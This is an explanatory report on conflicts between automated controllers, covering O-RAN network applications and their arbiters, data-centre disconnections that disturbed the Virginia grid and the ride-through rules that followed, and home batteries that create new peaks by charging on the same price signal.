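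Hashemi Natanzi and Tang compared four regimes, with five runs of six minutes each. The static regime had fixed quotas and no controllers. The single regime had only the latency controller, and the direct regime had both controllers. The arbitrated regime added AURA, a program that checks every proposed change before it reaches the network. Each run included two periods of heavier traffic in slice 1. The table shows how far the settings moved after the first 40 seconds, and how often each slice missed its target.

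| Regime | Movement of slice 1's quota (blocks) | Movement of the cap (blocks) | Slice 1 delay too long | Slice 2 throughput too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0 | 0 | 82.8% | 0.6% |
| Single | 19.0 | 0 | 81.7% | 55.0% |
| Direct | 10.4 | 8.4 | 84.5% | 40.2% |
| Arbitrated | 1.4 | 0.4 | 92.9% | 0.3% |

Slice 2 did worst when the latency controller ran alone, missing its target in 55.0 per cent of measurements, compared with 40.2 per cent when both controllers ran. Most of the harm therefore came from the latency controller shifting the burden onto slice 2, which can happen without a second controller. Slice 1 gained almost nothing, because latency in the simulated network often exceeded 18 milliseconds whatever the quota, so the blocks the controller kept adding could barely help.

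The cause of slice 2's large loss of throughput is less clear. If its quota stayed at the initial 18 blocks while slice 1's rose to 48, proportional shrinking would still leave it about 13 blocks. One phone given 13 blocks in a separate test reached 17 megabits per second, twice the target. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also found that an uneven split sometimes starved one phone because the simulator ran short of computing power. They rule this out for the main runs because processor use stayed near 10 per cent, compared with 64 to 71 per cent when the fault occurred. However, the lower figure is an average over groups of processor cores, while the higher one is for individual program threads.

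The cap moved by 8.4 blocks on average when both controllers ran. It did not move when the latency controller ran alone, because that controller cannot change it. The paper attributes the movement to the interaction between the controllers, but the energy controller did not run alone in any of the four regimes, so the experiment cannot show how much of the movement requires both.

The paper's explanation for repeated movement is delay. About seven seconds pass between a change and the first decision that takes its effect into account, mostly because the controllers act only every five seconds. A controller therefore takes about two steps in the same direction before its first step shows up in the measurements. If the combined reaction of the two controllers is also strong enough to enlarge a deviation each time round, the settings never come to rest. The paper gives a sketch of a proof that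 the swings are then at least

step size × (delay ÷ time between actions, rounded up) = 2 × 2 = 4 blocks.

During and after the second period of heavy traffic, the cap moved by 0, 2, 0, 2 and 6 blocks in the five runs. Only one run reached the predicted minimum, and each two-block movement was a single step. The disturbance can return when traffic changes, but these figures do not show a lasting oscillation.

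### What the arbiter prevented

AURA does not need to know how a controller makes its decisions. Each controller submits a proposed change, and AURA applies three checks:

- The new quotas must add up to no more than the cap, the cap must not exceed the cell's 51 blocks, and slice 1's quota must stay above a minimum.
- Nobody may have changed the same setting in the past eight seconds. Because this is longer than the seven-second delay, each decision can take the effect of the previous change into account.
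- The change must be at least one block, which filters out proposals that do nothing.

If proposals conflict, those that restore a service target take priority over those that save energy.

With these checks, the cap moved by 0.4 blocks instead of 8.4, and slice 2 almost always met its target. Over the five runs, AURA rejected 548 proposals: 537 failed the check on the totals, 11 failed the waiting time and none failed the minimum size. The waiting time, which addresses the delay, therefore blocked few proposals directly, though some that failed on the totals might have failed it as well.

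Slice 1 did worst under arbitration, with its delay too long in 92.9 per cent of measurements. AURA typically settled with quotas of 26 and 18 blocks, which exactly filled the cap of 44, so the latency controller could not raise slice 1's quota and the energy controller could not lower the cap. Helping slice 1 would have required raising its quota and the cap together, but each proposal can change only one setting. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang suggest allowing combined proposals.

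That deadlock explains only part of the result, because slice 1 had more blocks than in the static regime. When the researchers fixed the settings at 26, 18 and 44 and ran no controllers, the delay was too long in 87.0 per cent of measurements. About six percentage points remain unexplained, which may be partly due to chance because there were only five runs.

The static regime matched or beat arbitration on both service targets. AURA repaired harm the controllers had caused, but the controllers brought no measured improvement in service. The lower cap might save energy in a real network, but the experiment did not measure this.

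The results come from one simulated cell, so they cover neighbours that share a pool of blocks but not interference between cells. The simulation also omits moving phones and fading signals. Both controllers are rule-based, so AURA's effect on learned controllers has not been tested.

In the open-source 5G software that the researchers started from, the standard interface for controlling slices confirmed every command without carrying it out, and it reported random data. The researchers had to write the missing part themselves, and they warn that other studies measure nothing if they use this interface without checking that commands take effect.

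### Testing applications before deployment

AURA acts once the applications are running, whereas *PACIFISTA* (2024) presents a system that checks them for conflicts before deployment. It runs each application alone in a test environment and records which settings it chooses and how the network performs. The resulting profile is a set of cumulative distributions, which show how often each setting or measurement was at or below a given value. The system then compares the profiles of different applications and scores the severity of each conflict. An operator can refuse an application if the score is too high, or remove others until the score is acceptable.

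*Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues, 2026) explains the two distances behind the score. The first is the largest vertical gap between two cumulative curves, and the second is the area between the curves divided by the range of values. If one application always assigns 20 blocks and another always assigns 22, on a scale that covers 50 blocks, the first distance is 1, the maximum, even though the assignments are almost the same. The second distance is only 2/50, or 0.04. *PACIFISTA* therefore uses the second distance to measure severity.

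In their own experiment, Brach del Prever and colleagues set the severity to the average of the area distances for throughput and for data waiting to be sent. They used two rule-based xApps, one that removes blocks to save energy and one that adds blocks to increase throughput. The distance between the two was 0.59 for the number of blocks, but 0.23 for throughput and 0.16 for waiting data, which gives a severity of 0.20. Two applications can therefore differ greatly in a setting while users notice little difference. The score measures how different the applications are, and does not predict what will happen when both run.

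The 2026 study adds such a prediction. When two applications set the same parameter, the most recent command applies until the next one replaces it, so an application that acts more often has more influence. The method gives application i the weight

wᵢ = (1/τᵢ) / (1/τ₁ + 1/τ₂ + …)

where τᵢ is the time between its actions. An application that acts every 2 seconds gets a weight of 0.83 against one that acts every 10 seconds, which gets 0.17. The predicted distribution is the weighted average of the separate profiles, so nobody has to test every combination of applications and intervals.

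Timing can make an application's influence differ from its weight. Suppose two applications each act once a second, one 0.2 seconds after the other. The later command then applies for 0.8 seconds of every second, although the formula gives both applications equal weight. Brach del Prever and colleagues therefore suggest adjusting the weights to reflect how long each command stays active.

The tests ran on Colosseum, a large testbed that connects real radio hardware through emulated signal paths. They used one base station and three phones moving through an emulated centre of Rome. The table gives the area distance between the predicted and measured distributions for the slice with the most traffic, where 0 means a perfect prediction.

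| Time between actions (energy / throughput application) | Blocks | Throughput | Waiting data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s / 1 s | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 2 s / 10 s | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 10 s / 2 s | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

These errors are small compared with the differences between the applications themselves. The method did less well on the largest vertical gap, which reached 0.45 for the number of blocks when the energy application acted five times as often as the other, and was at most 0.29 everywhere else. In the 0.45 case, the method predicted low allocations more often than they occurred. The energy application removes only three blocks at a time and leaves enough for current demand, so the network rarely reached the lowest allocations.

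The test was also fairly undemanding. The three phones requested only 3.5 megabits per second in total, and throughput differed little between the two applications even when each ran alone. More fundamentally, the method assumes that an application behaves the same way alongside others as it does alone. Brach del Prever and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may fall when applications react strongly to one another. For example, if the latency controller from the AURA testbed were profiled alone, the profile would not show how it responds to a changing cap. Profiling is therefore likely to be least reliable at predicting feedback loops between applications, where prediction is most needed.

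### Resolving conflicts in a running network

Several studies from 2026 try to handle conflicts that testing has missed. A monitor has to detect a drop in performance, then identify the application that caused it. Wadud and colleagues estimate that a modern cell has more than 2,000 adjustable parameters. Even 20 applications sharing five parameters produce about 10,000 combinations to check. The researchers trained neural networks to classify conflicts and tested them on artificial data and on a simulated cellular network with cell locations from Dublin. The neural networks were 3.2 times as fast as a rule-based classifier and almost perfectly accurate. However, the training data came from the researchers' own conflict generator, so the results are weaker evidence of how well the method would classify conflicts that nobody has yet described.

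Once the system has found a conflict, it must choose a setting. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues, 2026) simulates an energy-saving application and a coverage application that request different transmission powers for the same cell. An arbiter tests blends of the two requests on a digital twin, a simulation that runs alongside the network, and picks the one with the best balance of throughput and energy use.

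A digital twin can become less accurate as traffic and interference change on the real network. The arbiter therefore keeps a running average of the error between predicted and observed results. If the error grows too large, it stops using the twin and returns to the setting that has performed best so far. When the researchers made the twin wrong by 10 decibels, a factor of ten in signal power, this fallback cut the loss relative to the best possible choice from 11.19 to 0.55 on their scale. The operator still has to decide how much throughput to give up for a given energy saving.

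*CoSlice* (Wang, Choi and Chen, 2026) tests learned controllers in a 5G testbed with a simulated radio. Each slice has its own controller, which requests blocks from a shared budget. The controller is penalised both for missing service targets and for the number of blocks it requests. A language model reviews the whole network at longer intervals and adjusts the relative weight of the two penalties for each controller. Slices missed their targets by less under this method than under the others tested, both on average and in the worst cases.

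*Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to choose which applications to run. An operator states a goal, such as keeping delay below 400 milliseconds for augmented reality. One model selects applications for it from a catalogue of 17, and the system rejects the goal if it cannot meet it without breaking an existing one. If performance falls short after deployment, another model diagnoses the conflict and the system tries again. In ten test cases, the system met all its targets 28.6 per cent more often than the best earlier methods and accepted over 15 times as many new goals.

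Li and colleagues also ran a proof of concept with real radio transmissions. Their method protects existing users through an explicit rule, which is more than most independently written applications offer. But it detects some conflicts only after applications have been deployed and a target has been missed, so on a live network these failures would affect customers.

### Specifications and live networks

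The O-RAN Alliance has been working on conflicts one interface at a time. Its *74 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since July 2024* (2024) announced a first technical report on conflict mitigation, which covers only xApps and the commands they send to base stations and makes recommendations for later binding specifications. Its *60 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since March 2025* (2025) announced a study of conflicts between the policies that the slower platform sends to the faster one.

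Work on conflicts between rApps came later. O-RAN ALLIANCE's *59 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since March 2026* (2026) includes the first report on managing conflicts in the services that rApps use, along with a second version of the policy study. Both studies make recommendations, but neither requires vendors to build a particular arbiter.

Software for part of this task already exists. Slides from the O-RAN Software Community, which develops open-source programs for these networks, describe a conflict manager that an xApp can ask for guidance before it acts. It handles direct conflicts, where several xApps request different values for the same parameter. The xApp has to start the exchange, so the protection depends on vendors writing xApps that request this guidance.

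Very little evidence comes from operators' live networks. Wadud and colleagues give several reasons: vendors keep the code of most xApps private, conflicts do not always appear when researchers run applications together, and operators restrict experiments that could disrupt service. The industry's own material consists mostly of demonstrations. *Autonomy breaks without coordination*, from TM Forum, an association of telecommunications companies, warns that independent applications can take conflicting actions, but it presents a proof of concept rather than measurements of an incident. Le Maistre (2026), in *The AI-Native Telco*, introduces a project involving Red Hat and Ericsson that manages such conflicts for emergency services in Stockholm, but it too gives no data on harm to users.

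The lack of reported incidents is weak evidence that the problem is rare. According to O-RAN ALLIANCE's *News & Events*, several operators were deploying networks based on the alliance's specifications in 2026, but these networks don't have to run competing applications from different vendors. Operators that do run them also have little reason to publish any failures.

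## Why did data centres protecting themselves disturb the power grid?

The evidence from power grids, unlike that from cellular networks, includes live incidents. In July 2024, February 2025 and July 2026, data centres in northern Virginia abruptly stopped drawing power from the grid. The first two events each removed about 1,500 megawatts of demand, more than a large nuclear reactor produces, and the third removed more than twice as much.

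Simple protection logic, not AI, disconnected these buildings, though some of them run AI systems. This logic switches a building to batteries or generators when the grid voltage leaves a set range. Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, writes in POWER's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a personal commentary on the 2026 event, that the equipment "did exactly what it was set to do". The data centres caused harm without malfunctioning, and their controllers did no learning.

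### Why losing demand raises frequency and voltage

The generators on an interconnected grid turn in step, and in North America they produce alternating current at 60 cycles per second (60 hertz). Steam, gas or water pushes each turbine while the electrical load resists the motion. If demand suddenly falls, the push exceeds the resistance, so the generators speed up and the frequency rises across the whole grid. Controllers at the power stations then reduce the push, but this takes several seconds.

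Voltage is more local. Some of it is lost as current flows through lines and transformers, so grid companies install capacitor banks near heavy users to raise it. When those users disconnect, less current flows and less voltage is lost, but the capacitors keep raising it. The voltage stays too high until operators or automatic switches disconnect them. Engineers express voltage as a fraction of its normal value, so 1.07 on a 230-kilovolt line means about 246 kilovolts.

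Grid companies watch both quantities because large deviations can damage equipment or cause more of it to disconnect. A data centre's protection logic measures only the voltage at its own building, not the surplus power that the data centre leaves on the grid for other companies' power stations to absorb.

### Three dips in sixteen seconds

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the mandatory reliability standards for the continent's main power grids. Its January 2025 report, *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, reconstructs the first Virginia event.

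At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a surge-protection device failed on a 230-kilovolt line, causing a short circuit and a dip in voltage. Protective relays disconnected the line within a fraction of a second. Such relays reconnect a line automatically because many faults are temporary. This fault was permanent, so each reconnection caused another short circuit and another dip in voltage.

| Dip | Seconds after the first | Duration (milliseconds) | Cause |
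|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 | The device fails |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 | Both ends of the line reconnect |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 | End A reconnects |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 | End B reconnects |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 | End A reconnects |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 | End B reconnects |

During the dips, the voltage near the data centres fell to between 25% and 40% of normal. Data centres protect themselves against such dips with uninterruptible power supplies. The most common designs run the computers from a battery during the dip and return them to grid power once the voltage recovers. Another design uses a flywheel and a diesel engine, and typically stays on its own power until somebody switches it back by hand.

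Some data centres also had a counter for these dips. With typical settings, it moves the building to backup power after three dips within one minute and keeps it there until staff manually reconnect the building to the grid. This is a sensible precaution for the building, because repeated dips may mean the supply is failing, and the batteries only last long enough to start a generator.

The third dip came 15.9 seconds after the first. About 1,260 of the 1,500 megawatts of load left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours. No grid equipment disconnected any of the customers. NERC attributes most of the loss to how the line's reconnection sequence interacted with the counters.

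Changing either controller could have prevented most of the loss. If the grid company had delayed the reconnection that caused the third dip, and each later reconnection, by 45 seconds, no 60-second period would have contained three dips, and a counter with the typical setting would never have reached its limit. Any customers who depended on that line would have waited longer for power. A data-centre owner could instead have set the counter to tolerate six dips. NERC recommends that grid companies consider sensitive customers when they configure automatic reconnection.

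The event was large because so many similar devices were involved. *Data Center Event*, a NERC presentation (Bauer, 2025), reports that the lost demand came from about 60 data-centre connections at 25 to 30 substations, ranging from 2 to 85 megawatts each. The average connection, at 25 megawatts, would hardly have affected the grid on its own. But all the counters responded to the same dips, much as clients that follow one monitor all choose the same server. Savalia adds that the industry copies standard designs from site to site, so similar equipment disconnects together.

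The consequences were mild. Frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 1.07 times its normal level, and operators removed capacitor banks to bring it down. NERC judged that neither rise threatened reliability, but warned that larger losses of load could do so.

### A larger loss in two waves

The event of 22 July 2026 began on a 230-kilovolt line belonging to Dominion, the local utility. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents preliminary findings from an investigation by Dominion and PJM, which runs the transmission grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC. One of the line's conductors pulled loose from its fitting at 7:56 a.m., apparently because badly tightened bolts had overheated it. The relays cleared each short circuit correctly, within two or three cycles of the current.

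The reconnection attempts followed almost the same schedule as in 2024. After the first fault and an immediate retry, the two ends of the line reconnected 16, 21, 76 and 81 seconds later. Dominion recorded a loss of 2,970 megawatts 24 seconds after the first fault, and another of 1,099 megawatts 67 seconds after that.

*PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*, on PJM's own news site, PJM Inside Lines, reports that when the first data centres disconnected, the grid voltage rose, and the high voltage led others to switch to backup power. If so, this was in effect a cascade, in which the second group was reacting to the first group's disconnection as well as to the original fault.

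The timing leaves some doubt about this explanation. Dominion's log puts the second wave at 7:57:40, ten seconds after the last failed reconnection, so further dips may have contributed. PJM's chart marks the low point of demand at 7:56:45, almost a minute earlier. The two records give different times for the loss of load, and establishing what triggered the second wave would require measurements from the data centres. PJM says only that the transfer was probably due to how the sites respond to voltage disturbances, and has not said how much of the loss came from counters.

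The figures for the total also differ:

| Measure | Megawatts |
|---|---|
| Two waves added together | 4,069 |
| Fall in demand in Dominion's area (17,448 to 13,579) | 3,869 |
| Fall in demand across PJM (99,984 to 96,205) | 3,779 |

The sum of the waves is 290 megawatts larger than the net fall in demand across PJM. Some computers may have returned to grid power between the waves, or other customers may have increased their demand during the same minute. PJM and Dominion do not explain the difference.

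Dominion's area lost about 22 per cent of its demand, while PJM as a whole lost 3.8 per cent. Dominion's share was higher because the data centres are close together. Those in Loudoun County can draw up to about 4,250 megawatts and those in neighbouring Prince William County up to about 2,190, and both groups switched to backup power.

The surplus spread well beyond Virginia. Within 30 seconds, the net flow of power from PJM to neighbouring grids rose from 2,119 to 5,304 megawatts. Frequency reached 60.092 hertz. Capacitor banks disconnected automatically, operators switched on equipment that lowers voltage, and generators near the data centres adjusted their output to help lower it. PJM brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes, while the standard allows 30, and the data centres returned within half an hour.

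In August, PJM said that the grid had suffered no significant reliability impacts. In November, however, PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026) called the transfers "serious threats". Both statements can be true because a grid can survive an event that would have been dangerous in worse conditions, but PJM made the second while asking regulators to approve new rules.

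This problem has also occurred outside Virginia. *Best Practices for Large Load Interconnections* (Zahedi, Zamani and Anilkumar, 2025) reports 25 load losses of 100 to 400 megawatts each at cryptocurrency mines in Texas and on the eastern grid between late 2023 and early 2025. Like data centres, these mines run large numbers of computers behind power electronics.

### Power swings from AI training

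The Virginia events did not depend on what the computers were calculating, but AI training can also disturb a grid during normal operation. Thousands of chips work on one model in step, repeatedly calculating and then exchanging results. They use less power while they wait for data, so the whole site's demand can rise and fall with each round.

The speed of these swings matters as well as their size. Groups of generators in distant regions naturally oscillate against one another, typically about once every 1 to 10 seconds. A load that varies at a similar rate can make these oscillations grow, as small pushes do with a playground swing. *Integrating Large Loads Performance Requirements*, from the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), an association of grid engineers, lists such oscillations among the possible effects of large loads whose power use fluctuates rapidly.

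Zahedi and colleagues discuss the swings in power demand from AI training in general terms, without measurements, so this example uses invented figures to show what smoothing involves. Suppose a site draws 100 megawatts for one second while its chips calculate, then 60 megawatts for the next second while they exchange results. Its demand swings by 40 megawatts once every two seconds, or at 0.5 hertz.

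One remedy is to give the chips useless calculations during the pauses. This holds demand at 100 megawatts instead of an average of 80, so the site uses 25 per cent more electricity. Another is to limit how quickly the chips may change their power use, which can slow the training. A third is to install a battery or capacitor on site, which could hold demand at 80 megawatts by supplying 20 for one second and absorbing 20 for the next. Each cycle takes less than 6 kilowatt-hours, about as much as a small household battery holds, but delivering 20 megawatts at once, millions of times a year, is difficult.

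Utilities limit such swings in different ways. Zahedi and colleagues report that Southern Company, which serves several southeastern states, allows a large customer to change its demand by at most 20 megawatts per minute. The demand of the site in the example changes by twice that amount in an instant, so the site would have to remove almost the whole swing. Dominion instead limits sudden voltage changes at the customer's connection to 3 per cent. This limit more closely reflects the harm to neighbours, and it permits larger swings where the local grid is strong. PJM plans to develop its own limits on the rate of change in early 2027.

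### The rules at the end of 2026

Ride-through means staying connected to the grid during a short disturbance instead of switching to backup power. Until recently, few rules in North America required it of electricity users. The main measures of 2026 differ on this point:

| Measure | Whom it covers | Minimum ride-through? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC alert, May | Grid companies already registered with NERC | No | Responses were due by 3 August |
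| ERCOT rule, July | New large computing sites on the main Texas grid | Yes | In force since 1 August |
| NERC's first standards | Computing sites of at least 50 megawatts, connected at 100 kilovolts or more, and grid companies | No | Submitted to the federal regulator in November |
| PJM rule | New and existing computing sites of at least 50 megawatts | Yes | Submitted in November, with a proposed start on 16 January 2027 |

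In its alert, NERC asked grid companies to improve how they model, study and monitor large computing sites. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) explains that only companies already registered with NERC had to respond, and these did not include data centres.

ERCOT, which runs the main Texas grid, went further. Its final rule, summarised in *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026), requires a site to return to at least 90 per cent of its previous demand within two seconds of the voltage recovering from a dip. The requirement for dips to between 0.5 and 0.8 of normal voltage applies fully only from 2028. Sites that were operating or had approval to switch on by 14 November 2025 are exempt, as are some with earlier connection agreements.

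The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has to approve NERC's standards before they take effect in the United States. In July 2026, FERC ordered NERC to submit the first standards for computing sites by 31 December and a plan for further ones by 1 March 2027 (*Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026). The order sets no technical limits for data centres.

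The first standards cover basics such as connection studies, modelling data, communications, coordination of protection equipment and the recording of disturbances, according to NERC's *Standards Announcement Project 2026-02 Computational Loads* (2026). They passed their final ballot in October. An earlier draft covered sites from 20 megawatts at 60 kilovolts, but *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) gives the balloted thresholds as 50 megawatts and 100 kilovolts. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM both submitted proposals to FERC in November.

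Wharton expects NERC to add minimum ride-through requirements in 2027. *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026) reports that a NERC working group has recommended the Texas rule as the baseline, with local changes where studies justify them.

### Would the proposed rule have kept the data centres connected?

PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026), from September, gives detailed limits:

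| Voltage, as a fraction of normal | Minimum time a site must ride through |
|---|---|
| Above 1.20 | None |
| Above 1.10, up to 1.20 | 1 second |
| 0.90 to 1.10 | No time limit |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 2 seconds |
| 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.5 seconds |
| Below 0.50 | 0.25 seconds |

The dips of July 2024 fell below 0.50, but none lasted longer than 0.066 seconds, so a site would have had to ride through each one. The later rise to 1.07 is also within the range where sites must stay connected.

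When the voltage falls below 0.50, the draft lets a site reduce its demand as far as necessary, so that batteries can briefly take over and the computers do not have to endure the dip. The site must then return to 90 per cent of its earlier demand within two seconds of the voltage recovering. The rule therefore leaves the first layer of protection largely intact and restricts the layer that keeps a building off the grid for hours.

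A rule covering only single dips would not have been enough, because a counter can disconnect a site that has survived every dip so far. PJM's draft forbids schemes that switch to backup power solely because of the number of disturbances. If equipment limitations make a counter necessary, it must tolerate at least six disturbances in 90 seconds. Both Virginia sequences had six faults in about 82 seconds, just within that limit. Egan and Choi report that American Electric Power, another utility in PJM's region, requires large customers to ride through at least two consecutive voltage disturbances, which would still allow a counter that disconnects on the third.

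PJM says the July 2026 event would have had less impact if the data centres had followed its proposed standards. This is plausible for the first wave, since the faults were short. Whether the standards would have helped in the second wave depends on how high the voltage rose at each site and for how long.

### Who should bear the cost?

Grid operators argue that the data centres are shifting a growing risk onto everyone else. David Souder, who heads system operations at PJM, called the transfers "unsustainable" in PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes Reliability Standards to Manage Large Load Disconnection Events* (2026). PJM already serves about 10,000 megawatts of large computing sites and forecasts up to 30,000 more by 2030. If a similar share of that larger load disconnected at once, the surplus power could exceed what the power stations can absorb. Souder wants the proposed requirements in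 place before new sites connect.

PJM also argues from precedent. Wind and solar plants used to disconnect during minor disturbances because of how their power electronics were set. PJM adopted voluntary ride-through guidelines for them in 2019, and Savalia notes that mandatory standards eventually applied to these plants.

A data centre's own interests favour switching to battery power early. Savalia writes that a transfer to battery costs nothing while "a dropped rack costs everything", so engineers chose cautious thresholds when the industry was too small to affect the grid. Staying connected lets a disturbance reach further into the building. Owners may also have to install fault recorders, share their protection settings and run tests that raise and lower the voltage by 10 per cent while the computers are working. Some sites need only new settings, but others need changes to suppliers'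 software or a redesign that takes years, and some existing equipment cannot comply at all.

Savalia nevertheless supports ride-through and wants owners to retire counters that keep a site off the grid for hours. He describes the kinds of expense to expect but gives no cost figures, so his commentary does not show whether the expense exceeds the benefit to the grid. He also asks grid companies to publish their reconnection sequences, because data centre operators need them to coordinate their settings.

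The case for early action is strongest for the counters, because they account for most of the 2024 loss and changing a count or a time window should often be cheaper than replacing power equipment. The case for strict voltage limits at every existing site is less clear without cost figures.

Exempting existing sites, as Texas does, avoids expensive alterations but leaves in place the equipment that caused the earlier events. PJM proposes to give existing sites one year to comply. Its September draft would allow only 90 days for sites already contributing to problems such as unstable voltage, although PJM said it was exploring extensions to both deadlines.

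## Do batteries and cars that charge when power is cheap create new peaks?

Home batteries and electric cars can start charging together because similar programs react to the same price, much as the data centres in Virginia disconnected from the grid together because similar equipment reacted to the same voltage dips. Each charging surge is far smaller than the Virginia disconnection, but it falls on a local grid where one transformer may serve a single street.

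Such a transformer can be fairly small because neighbours' demand rarely peaks at the same moment. *The overlooked price feedback* (Lion Hirth, 2026) simulates 100 German households whose individual hourly peaks average 7.2 kilowatts. Their highest combined demand is only 169 kilowatts, or about 1.7 per household. If the households all respond to the same price, their demand can peak at the same time.

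### Six batteries on one street

An energy-management program takes the electricity prices for the coming hours, forecasts the household's demand and decides when to charge or discharge. In the simplest case, it minimises

bill = sum over all hours of price × (demand + charging − discharging)

within the limits of the battery's power and capacity. For a car, it must also reach a certain charge by the time of departure. The price per unit doesn't depend on how much the household buys, so the best plan uses the cheapest hour at full power before moving on to the next cheapest. The program optimises but need not learn, and if the cheap hours are the same every night, a plain timer does almost as well.

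Suppose ten households share a transformer that can carry 25 kilowatts. Each uses 2 kilowatts from 5 to 9 p.m. and 0.5 kilowatts at night. Electricity costs 30 cents per kilowatt-hour in the evening, 10 cents from 2 to 4 a.m., and 11 cents from 1 to 2 a.m. and from 4 to 5 a.m. Six households install batteries that store 8 kilowatt-hours and charge at up to 4 kilowatts. The table ignores losses.

| Arrangement | Street's demand at 7 p.m. (kW) | Street's demand at 3 a.m. (kW) | Daily saving per battery |
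|---|---|---|---|
| No batteries | 20 | 5 | – |
| Six batteries charge at full power, 2 to 4 a.m. | 8 | 29 | €1.60 |
| Six batteries charge at half power, 1 to 5 a.m. | 8 | 17 | €1.56 |

Charging at full power overloads the transformer and saves each household only 4 cents a day more than charging at half power. But if only one household switches to half power, it loses the 4 cents and the street still draws 27 kilowatts. No household's bill reflects the transformer's limit, so no charging program takes it into account.

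### New peaks in simulations and trials

Hirth searched more than 360 papers and found 19 that measure how home batteries affect the local grid when they respond to prices. Eighteen are simulations, and almost all report new peaks. In one of them, Riedel and colleagues (2024) modelled 74 houses in south-west Germany and found that hourly prices raised the combined peak from 105 to 263 kilowatts. Lilienkamp and Namockel (2025) simulated 940 households, half of them with electric cars. The simulated transformers were overloaded about 4,800 times a year under variable prices and never under a flat price.

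Some results are milder. In a simulation by Stute and Kühnbach (2023), the number of overloaded hours rose from 2 to 111 a year, but the highest load fell. The households had chosen different tariffs, so their devices did not all act together.

Thermostats that respond to prices can also act in sync, with many heating at once when the price is low and pausing when it is high. Holmberg and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,977 American homes with heat pumps. When prices changed every five minutes, the average change in the substation's load from one time step to the next rose from 101 to 870 kilowatts, about a tenth of peak load.

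The only field experiment among the 19 battery studies comes from Britain. Lopez Garcia, Metcalfe and colleagues (2026) studied 708 installations of solar panels and batteries at low-income households, and chose at random which households to encourage to take part. The tariff was cheapest from 2 to 5 a.m. and most expensive from 4 to 7 p.m. According to Hirth's summary, electricity imports peaked at 2 a.m., at a level about 40 per cent higher than the evening peak had been before installation.

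BusinessGreen's *Few better uses of public money* (2026) reports, apparently from the same trial, that solar panels and batteries cut the households' bills by two thirds. The trial's apparent registration, *Warm Home Discount Industry Initiative Scheme* (Metcalfe and Schein, 2025), gives an end date of December 2027, so more data may follow.

The British result is good evidence of herding, because an average over many households can only rise this much if a large share of them charge at the same time. But a household average doesn't show whether any street's transformer was overloaded. That depends on how many of these households the transformer serves and how much spare capacity it has.

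In a Canadian trial, Bailey and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 202 owners of electric cars in Alberta to groups, and paid one group to charge outside peak hours. The researchers then grouped the cars, ten at a time, on imaginary transformers. The payment more than doubled the number of times these transformers would have exceeded their capacity.

### Hirth's objection

All 18 battery simulations assume that charging doesn't affect the wholesale price, the price at which electricity companies buy power. Hirth argues that this assumption explains most of the new peaks. Although a single battery has no noticeable effect on the price, millions charging in the cheapest hour make that hour more expensive.

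His model covers a year in Germany. Half of the 100 households on each local grid have solar panels, and up to 50 have a battery like those in the example above. The households pay the hourly wholesale price plus a fixed network charge. Each battery follows the schedule that minimises its owner's bill, calculated with perfect foresight within each month. The model assumes 190,000 identical local grids, so with 50 batteries on each, the national fleet can charge at 38 gigawatts (a gigawatt is a million kilowatts).

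The wholesale price depends on net load, which is national demand minus wind and solar output, plus whatever storage is charging and minus whatever it is discharging:

price in euros per megawatt-hour = 0.0018 × (net load in gigawatts)³ + a remainder

The remainder covers price movements that net load does not explain. On one December night in the model, net load falls to 17 gigawatts, which gives a price of about €9 without the remainder. If the whole fleet then charged at full power, net load would rise to 55 gigawatts and the price to about €300, so no owner would want to charge in that hour.

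The model therefore solves for an equilibrium in which the prices also match total demand, including demand from the batteries. At this equilibrium, no battery can save money by changing its schedule, and the fleet fills the dip in net load until its charging hours cost about the same. On the December night, this happens at about 34 gigawatts and €71.

The table shows how the peak changes when half of households own a battery, compared with when none do. The peak is the average over the busiest 1 per cent of hours.

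| Case | Fixed prices | Prices that respond |
|---|---|---|
| Main case, imports | +83% | −6% |
| Main case, exports | +1% | −15% |
| Batteries twice as large and powerful, imports | +224% | +12% |
| Demand measured in Zurich instead of artificial profiles, imports | +133% | +23% |

With fixed prices, new import peaks appear once 15 to 20 per cent of households have a battery. When prices can respond, the peak is lower in every variation Hirth tried, but not always below the original level.

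Hirth is also managing director of Neon Neue Energieökonomik, an electricity-sector consultancy. He discloses this role and states that nobody funded or commissioned the work and that no client saw the results before publication.

### Retailers have to predict the batteries

In practice, a household's price does not change while its battery is charging. Electricity companies buy most power in an auction the day before, which fixes the hourly prices, and the programs choose their schedules afterwards. Charging can affect the price only if somebody predicts it before the auction.

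Hirth assumes that retailers, the companies that sell power to households, predict the batteries' charging correctly. They have a reason to try, because a retailer that overlooks the batteries buys too little power for the cheap hours and has to pay for the shortfall later. If retailers keep making this mistake, trading firms can profit by buying power for those hours in the auction and selling it to them afterwards. This buying also raises the price of the cheap hours.

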